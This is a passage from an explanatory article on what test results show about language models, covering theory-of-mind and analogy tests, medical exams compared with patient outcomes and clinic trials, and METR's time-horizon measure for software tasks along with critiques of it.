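Guessing would give 50%. Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so ignorance of the word was probably not the problem. The version about the label is just as long as the one about the contents, so the extra length can't explain the jump to 90%. GPT-4 seems not to have inferred that someone who looks at a see-through container knows what it holds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, suggests that this inference is hard for a system that has learned about the world only from text.

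Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match the stories to familiar ones, because their additions didn't make the stories any more like the standard test. But they point out that knowing what others can recognise is arguably part of theory of mind. The sentence that raised the score to 90% therefore gave GPT-4 part of the reasoning that the test was supposed to measure.

Ullman had assumed that the changes wouldn't matter to people. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. The models did worse than the people, but failing an item that many adults get wrong is weak evidence that a machine lacks an ability adults have.

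### Models that reason before they answer

The models in these studies date from 2022 and 2023, and companies have since trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave false-belief tests to several of these newer models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations because the models might have seen the published ones in training. When the wording and content changed, the reasoning models performed more consistently than models that answered directly. De Haan and colleagues think the training made models more reliable at finding the right solution, but doubt that it gave them a fundamentally new way of thinking about minds.

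A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a version of the false-belief story in which the containers also change places. GPT-5 answered almost perfectly. The older GPT-4o sometimes expected the character to go to the spot where the right container had been, as if people remembered places and not containers.

Newer models may pass partly because companies have trained them on published failures, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call "training away" in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. This could raise the models' scores without changing how they work. Hu and colleagues imagine a machine that multiplies by looking up products in a table. Each time it fails, someone adds the missing product, so its score rises but its method stays the same. New stories with the same plot don't fully remove this worry, and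 Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for tests with radically different patterns.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) comes closer to this, because it tests whether models can plan actions that give someone else a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people 55%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0%. Memorised endings to familiar stories would help little here, so GPT-5's result is better evidence of a general ability than another perfect score on the story about the cat. The other models' low scores mean that we can conclude little about language models as a group.

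### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think researchers keep disagreeing partly because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Suppose that someone sees an action A and infers a mental state M, and call the steps from one to the other f:

person: M = f(A)

model: M′ = f′(A)

A model matches people's behaviour if it gives the answers they give (M′ = M), and matches their computation if it also reaches those answers in the same way (f′ = f). Most of the favourable evidence, such as Kosinski's scores, concerns the answers. Critics use altered stories to argue that the computation is different. Both sides can be right, because a model could match people's answers on the standard stories and still use a different computation.

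De Haan and colleagues explicitly choose the first meaning and treat anything that acts as if it has a skill as having it. Hu and colleagues prefer the second. They describe a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which a child or animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its forehead, but it doesn't recognise itself. Hu and colleagues also argue that nobody could list, let alone test, every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

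Psychologists don't agree on what f is. People may reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. Until psychologists settle this, nobody can check whether a model meets the requirement that f′ = f. Critics could also call the requirement mechanistic chauvinism, since another method might work just as well.

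A system can pass the tests that Hu and colleagues recommend without performing the same computation as a human. In one, a system learns from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The tester then checks whether the system expects a character to go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around it. A system that passes has learned something general about how agents act, whether or not it learned this the way humans do.

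Another approach is to work backwards from many choices to the strategy behind them. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. The employer, a computer program that adapts to the player, decides whether to inspect. The researchers compared three formulas for the employee's choices:

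- The player repeats whatever has paid off.
- The player predicts the employer from its past choices.
- The player also allows for how the employer will react to the player's own choices.

The third fitted people's choices best. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game. In a second game, it adjusted the number of "she thinks that I think" steps in its reasoning to suit its opponent, and did better than people.

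These formulas describe patterns in choices, and quite different internal steps could produce the same pattern. Sohail and colleagues also told some models to predict the opponent's move before each choice. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were worse than chance, so accurate prediction can't explain the increase. The model may have earned more by changing its choices more often, since the groups that switched more also tended to earn more.

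### Looking for John's belief inside a model

Researchers have also looked for beliefs in models' internal activity. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study that used stories written for experiments recording single neurons in people. In that study, Jamali and others found that language models' activity carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false.

To find out whether the models use this information to answer, researchers would have to change the models' internal activity and see how the answers change, as others have done with addition. They could alter only the part that seems to represent John's belief. If the model then said John would look in the box, but still said correctly where the cat was, this would be strong evidence that it represents John's belief separately from the facts. It wouldn't show that people do this in the same way, or that the model would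 answer correctly if the basket were transparent.

Looking inside a model could be especially useful after it fails a task. Millière and Rathkopf point out that this could in principle show whether the model has no mechanism for the task or has one that something else is suppressing. The model's answers alone are often not enough to tell which.

### If ABC becomes ABE

Millière and Rathkopf also discuss a dispute about analogy puzzles such as this one: if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models did at least as well as the average person on new puzzles of this kind.

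Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. In an invented example, the alphabet begins Q, D, H, T, B, M, X, A. If QDH becomes QDB, the last letter has moved forward two places, so TBM becomes TBA. The models did worse on such puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded in 2024 that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, something models of the time did badly without a tool such as a program they could run. People also have to keep track of positions, but they find it easy when the list is in front of them. On this view, the models may have understood the analogy but miscounted.

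A tester could check whether a model can count in the new alphabet by asking only which letter comes two places after M. If it can't answer, its failure on the full puzzle is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy. If it answers correctly every time and still fails the puzzle, trouble with counting doesn't explain the failure.

### Auxiliary task demands

Counting in the letter puzzles is an auxiliary task demand, something a test-taker has to do to succeed but that isn't part of the ability the test is meant to measure. Such demands can be hard to notice when people meet them without effort.

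Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that a model's score on a grammar test can depend on how it is tested. A researcher can ask the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or check which one the model assigns the higher probability. Models often do better with the second method because it doesn't require them to judge sentences explicitly, which is a separate skill from following grammar.

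People and models can also face different demands on the same test items. In an earlier study, people did better than models at making verbs agree with the right nouns in sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The dogs that the boy near the cars chases bark". But the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen repeated the test and gave the models a few worked examples first. The models then matched or outperformed the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

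If practice disqualifies the models' scores because the examples could have taught them the answer, it also disqualifies the scores of the people, who practiced too. Lampinen's result shows that the earlier gap was poor evidence that models couldn't process nested sentences, though it doesn't show that they process them as people do.

### What a failure shows

Altered items provide behavioural evidence, but researchers use them to argue about mechanisms, which is reasonable in principle. A system that repeats the label and one that tracks Sam's beliefs both say "chocolate" when the bag is opaque. They should give different answers when it is transparent, so the altered story can help tell them apart.

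A wrong answer to an altered story is stronger evidence that a system can't track beliefs if systems that can track them rarely get that story wrong. Suppose a system that just repeats the bag's label gets the transparent-bag story wrong 95% of the time. If systems that track beliefs get it wrong only 5% of the time, a wrong answer is 19 times as likely to come from a system that repeats the label. If see-through bags confuse belief-tracking systems half of the time, a wrong answer is only 1.9 times as likely. Testers should therefore give altered items to people rather than assume that everyone will pass.

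Researchers can also remove the suspected demand while still testing the ability. Strachan and colleagues did this with stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's newly bought curtains are horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear, so it scored below people. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it correctly answered every time that Lisa didn't know. GPT-4 could make the inference, but its caution had kept it from giving a definite answer.

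Llama 2 had outperformed people on the original question, to which the right answer is always no. Further variations suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know things, whatever the story. This kind of check therefore gave reason to discount Llama 2's success, as well as the other model's failure.

By this standard, the story about Mark provides the strongest evidence of the four alterations in Ullman's table. It requires no knowledge of transparent plastic, and Mark moved the cat himself. Davinci-003's answer that Mark thought the cat was in the basket showed that the model had no reliable way to keep track of who knew what. Its failure with the transparent bag is weaker evidence, because it might have tracked beliefs in other situations and missed only that Sam could see into the bag.

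The reason for a failure matters less to someone who is deciding whether to use a model. Hu and colleagues accept that a strict test with all its extra demands can be appropriate for a product that might harm its users. For example, an assistant might give away a surprise party because it didn't realise that the guest of honour could read the invitation through a clear envelope. The party is spoiled whether the assistant lacks theory of mind or only doesn't understand that people can see through clear envelopes.

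## Medical exams and medical care

Anyone who gives a chatbot a job has to predict how well it will do that job. Medical licensing authorities use exams to make this prediction about people, and researchers can check it against what happens to the doctors' patients. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical licensing exam.

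### Exam scores and deaths in hospital

Doctors in the United States need a medical degree and must pass each part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) compared the scores of doctors who had trained abroad on one part of the exam with their patients' outcomes years later. Patients of doctors with lower scores were more likely to die.

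USMLE (2023), the programme that runs the exam, announced a larger study of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. The patients had one of five conditions, such as pneumonia or a stroke, and more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists treated them. Doctors with higher scores had fewer patients die in hospital, and their patients went home sooner.

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 150,907 of these patients, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. The analysis allowed for differences between patients, such as age and other illnesses, and for some differences between doctors and hospitals. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, a patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). About 27 per 1,000 patients died, so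 this amounts to one or two fewer deaths per 1,000.

Nobody assigned patients to doctors at random, so part of the difference may have other causes, such as high scorers getting jobs in better-run departments. Exam results also predict some outcomes better than others. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (2018) links low marks in two British postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action. But *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* (2025) cites a review that found hardly any correlation between USMLE scores and supervisors' ratings of young doctors.

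The Pennsylvania studies suggest only that, among licensed doctors who treat these five conditions in the state's hospitals, higher scores go with slightly fewer patient deaths. Everyone in the data had passed the exam and worked as a doctor, so the studies can't show what would happen if someone who had only read the textbooks treated patients.

Even among doctors, what an exam score predicts depends on the group, as it does for university admission tests. When doctors had the same exam score, patients of those trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of those trained in the United States. A difference of three standard deviations in exam score is associated with a gap of about the same size.

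### Three ways to disappoint

Among doctors in Pennsylvania, a score one standard deviation higher goes with 6% lower odds of a patient dying. Those doctors examine patients, order tests, follow an illness for days and work with nurses. A model that only answers questions does none of this. If it scored two standard deviations above the average doctor, the same relationship would put its patients' odds of dying 12% below average (0.94² ≈ 0.88), but that prediction has no clear meaning until someone gives the model a particular job.

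The model could then do worse than its score suggests for three different reasons:

- It lacks the medical reasoning that the exam indicates in people. For instance, it might choose answers because their wording is familiar.
- It reasons well about a case on paper but lacks something the exam takes for granted in people, such as noticing that a patient has left out an important symptom.
- It gives good advice, but the people who use it don't tell it enough or don't follow what it says.

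The first two are facts about the model, and studying its mechanism could help explain them. The third isn't a fact about the model, because a program that reasoned exactly like an excellent doctor would also fail if its patients ignored it.

Bar exams raise the same problem. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam. A person with that score can usually interview a client and notice inconsistencies in their story, but the exam doesn't test these skills.

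### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the first kind of failure. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. In one question, the right answer had been to reassure the patient. A model that had worked this out should choose the new option, because reassurance was no longer listed.

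All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama 3.3 fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three models fell by 26 to 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should score the same on both versions.

That standard is too strict, because partial knowledge would also produce a drop. Suppose a student can answer 70% of the questions without seeing any options, and recognises the right answer to half of the rest when it is listed. She scores 85%. If the right answer is removed, she may settle for the most plausible option left, and her score could fall towards 70% even though she matches patterns no more than other students do. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to people, so nobody knows how far doctors' scores would fall. Still, partial knowledge is a poor explanation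 for a 38-point drop in a model that seemed to know four answers in five.

The two models that lost least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones trained to reason at length before answering. Companies now train most leading models this way, so the weakness may have shrunk since Bedi and colleagues ran their test in early 2025. But Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) still describe models as strong on specialist exam questions and weaker at complex medical reasoning. They built a benchmark whose questions researchers can keep regenerating, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorizing them.

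### A headache at the cinema

Exam questions usually give the relevant facts in a tidy paragraph, but patients don't. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters by examining whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do when they fall ill.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in such a situation. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

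The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants who used the models chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

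In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. In at least a third of all cases, a relevant condition came up in the conversation but the participant's answer didn't include it.

But the models also made mistakes. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants without medical training had little chance of picking out the right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full scenario with no user involved, the models recommended the right action only 56.3% of the time.

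Blame for missing facts is harder to assign. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask. If a model doesn't ask, one could say that the user told it too little or that it lacks a skill that doctors who take the exam are assumed to have. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having doctors chat with the same participants, which Bean and colleagues did not do. If the doctors got the missing facts, the model would be the problem. If they didn't, the problem would be the participants or the use of typed messages about an imaginary illness.

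The researchers checked whether exam scores would have predicted the results by testing the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The comparison covers only three models and ten scenarios, so it could have missed a modest relation, but probably not a strong one.

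Using language models in place of the participants didn't predict how real people would do either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. A developer who had relied on them would have expected the chatbots to help.

The models in this study date from 2024, and newer systems handle more of the doctor's side of the conversation. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every chat. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging about safety, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot took histories as well as a doctor. *Microsoft says its AI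 tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a system that works through a case step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on difficult cases. That test is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam, but it doesn't show how patients fare.

Doctors also keep getting new information after the first conversation, and they have to revise their judgment when a test comes back negative. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models don't do this dependably. An exam that presents each case once would not reveal the problem.

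### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

A clinic can find out whether a model helps without relying on an exam score, by giving the model to some of its staff and comparing the results. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has done this twice with a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. While an officer types notes, GPT-4o checks them in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must look at a red alert before they continue, but they make the final decision.

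Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. The AI tool flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians rated the records. They found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of this difference may reflect better notes, since the raters saw only the records and the tool prompts officers to write more down. Among patients who answered follow-up calls, 3.8% of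 the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers and followed their patients for 14 days. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned from the tool in one visit could use that knowledge in the next, even without the tool. Expert reviewers judged that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

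The main outcome, treatment failure (such as death or symptoms that didn't clear up), occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment could matter this much because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. Michigan Public reports the 23% as a "decrease in treatment failures", which hides that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

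So the trial doesn't show that patients benefited, but it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The link between licensing exam scores and patient deaths was easier to detect because researchers could use existing hospital records. If the tool improved care as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in exam score does among doctors, a trial with fewer than 10,000 patients would almost certainly have missed the improvement.

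*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. Researchers can measure something the tool affects directly, such as the quality of the notes, or something that matters more to patients but has many other causes, such as survival.

The Kenyan studies also show how much depends on the clinicians who receive the AI's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, where radiologists did no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

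Following the advice more often isn't always better, though. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when 16 Kenyan clinics were using such a tool. Its advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, which sounds like an excellent exam result, but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool helped remove a risk from the officer's own notes. The counts don't show whether the harm prevented was more serious than the harm added.

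### When the clinic changes the model

The trial's results don't depend on how GPT-4o gets from a note to an alert. If a health ministry wants better diagnoses and treatment plans for about four cents a patient, the trial is a reason to use AI Consult in similar clinics. Doctors likewise prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, although nobody fully understands how.

Unlike a drug, however, AI Consult may change after its trial. Penda designed it so that the clinics could switch to another model, and newer models were already available when the trial's results appeared. A higher exam score alone wouldn't show that a new model was at least as good at this job. Repeating the trial for every new model would be slow, and a trial large enough to measure treatment failures might take longer than the model stays in use.

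Penda could instead run both models on the same stored notes and have physicians compare the alerts without knowing which model produced them. This would quickly reveal common differences, but it could miss a dangerous mistake that the new model makes once in 10,000 visits. Knowing how the new model reaches its advice might help find such a mistake. Only a test in the clinics could show how officers respond to the new alerts.

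## Measuring AI by how long a task takes a person

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tries to make it easier to predict from test results how well an AI will do software work. It gives each AI a length of time as its score. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The score is based on how long people take, but the AI doesn't have to work the way a person does, or for as long.

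### From a stopwatch to a horizon

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks of very different lengths. Choosing the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Greatly speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

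Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful ones, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each AI, the researchers fitted a curve:

log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

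Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Suppose h is two hours and β is 1:

| Time the task takes a person | t/h | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 0.1 | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 20% |
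| 20 hours | 10 | 9% |

A research note by METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For p = 0.8, this gives 120 × 0.25 = 30 minutes, as in the table. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for two hours, since AIs are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore a better guide to the share of such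 tasks an AI can do than to whether it can do a particular one.

### From two seconds to a working week

| AI | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

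These figures come from several versions of the task suite, so small differences between the figures mean little. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). It has grown faster since their estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes forecasting in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

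By then, few tasks in the suite were still hard for the newest models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published the latest update in the series, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The drawback of longer tasks is that more of the human times are estimates. Researchers guessed the times for 21 of the 169 tasks in the original suite, experts estimated 29% of the times in the enlarged suite, and most of the times in the new suite are estimates.

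### Many steps, many chances to fail

In the original data, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks. That is a strong relation, given that people and AI models may have little in common. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that it holds because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

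Suppose a job consists of steps that take a person ten minutes each, and an AI gets each step right 95% of the time but can't repair its mistakes. It would finish a two-hour job 54% of the time (0.95¹²) and an eight-hour job 9% of the time (0.95⁴⁸). The longer job has more steps, so it takes the person more time and gives the AI more chances to fail. This is true even if the AI and the person carry out the steps differently.

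On this account, the time a task takes a person predicts an AI's success only where that time reflects the number of steps that depend on one another. METR therefore counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with the equation

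log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the AI and f converts human time into difficulty for AIs. METR's version makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls, with the same f and β for all 26 AIs. In a second, fuller version, each task also has a difficulty of its own, which can lie above or below the average for its length, and tasks from the same family tend to deviate together. This version also allows for the fact that repeated runs aren't independent. When an AI tried a task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs had been independent.

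The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. The half-hour tasks in this suite were barely harder for an AI than the two-minute ones.

In an invented example, β is 1, as in the table of success rates, but difficulty rises only a tenth as fast between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere. An AI with a 3-minute horizon then succeeds at 44% of 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement is enough to lift its horizon to 30 minutes. An AI with a 30-minute horizon succeeds at only 9% of five-hour tasks and has to raise that to 50% to reach a five-hour horizon. METR's chart would show both tenfold increases as jumps of the same height, but the second requires a much larger improvement.

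Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the curve held beyond the data used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. These measures combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks, so they overlap a good deal and are weaker evidence than 12 separate successes would be. Much of the gain came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the difference could have been due to chance. For some of the six, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

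The curved and straight versions nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the reanalysis barely changes the recent figures. It mostly changes the picture of earlier progress. For example, the gain between an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon was much smaller than it looks on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that multiplying the horizon by the same factor always represents the same gain, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

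Oddly, they also found that after rescaling, their estimates of ability, α, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of how able the AIs are, but with time labels that are somewhat wrong in one stretch. They think such numbers are still useful, but that anyone who believes the curve is bent shouldn't call them time horizons.

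### Whose two hours?

The people whose times were used to measure task length were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters with a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AIs did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. For example, a fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes might take a contractor two hours, and an AI's chance of success would be closer to its chance on a two-hour task. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

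The times also leave out people who failed. In the two suites with longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the growth rate the same.

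Errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort the measured growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data. Kwa and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs whose time estimates assume an engineer who knows the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those bugs, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's tasks. They suspect that the estimates for easy bugs were too low for a contractor who doesn't know the code. Changing whose time is used as the standard may therefore have been enough to double the apparent speed of progress.

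### Where human time stops helping

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other kinds of work, such as driving and operating a computer through its screen, often with less reliable data. Horizons in those domains had also grown exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a two-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of how an AI will do at two-hour tasks elsewhere.

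In some domains, such as answering questions about videos, human time was a weak predictor of AI success. One possible reason in the case of videos is that a person needs an hour to watch an hour of film, however easy the question is. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and others, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of tasks from the labour market.

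Even within software, AIs do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of the longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether the surroundings change while the AI works. Success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, but from a lower level.

The November update added tasks that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR staff judged useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

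*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, which Faisal's account of the same comparison puts at about 16 and 9 minutes. The gap is probably due in part to the companies' work being messier. It could also be due in part to how task length was measured, if the companies used the time their own experienced staff would need. In METR's small experiment, that choice alone made a 5- to 18-fold difference.

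BRIDGE, a method from February 2026, estimates how long a task would take a person from how well AIs do on it. This would save paying professionals to attempt week-long tasks, but it works only if the relation between human time and difficulty for AIs is both stable and steep. On the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks that are equally difficult for AIs could take a person two minutes or thirty.

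### Useful without equal steps

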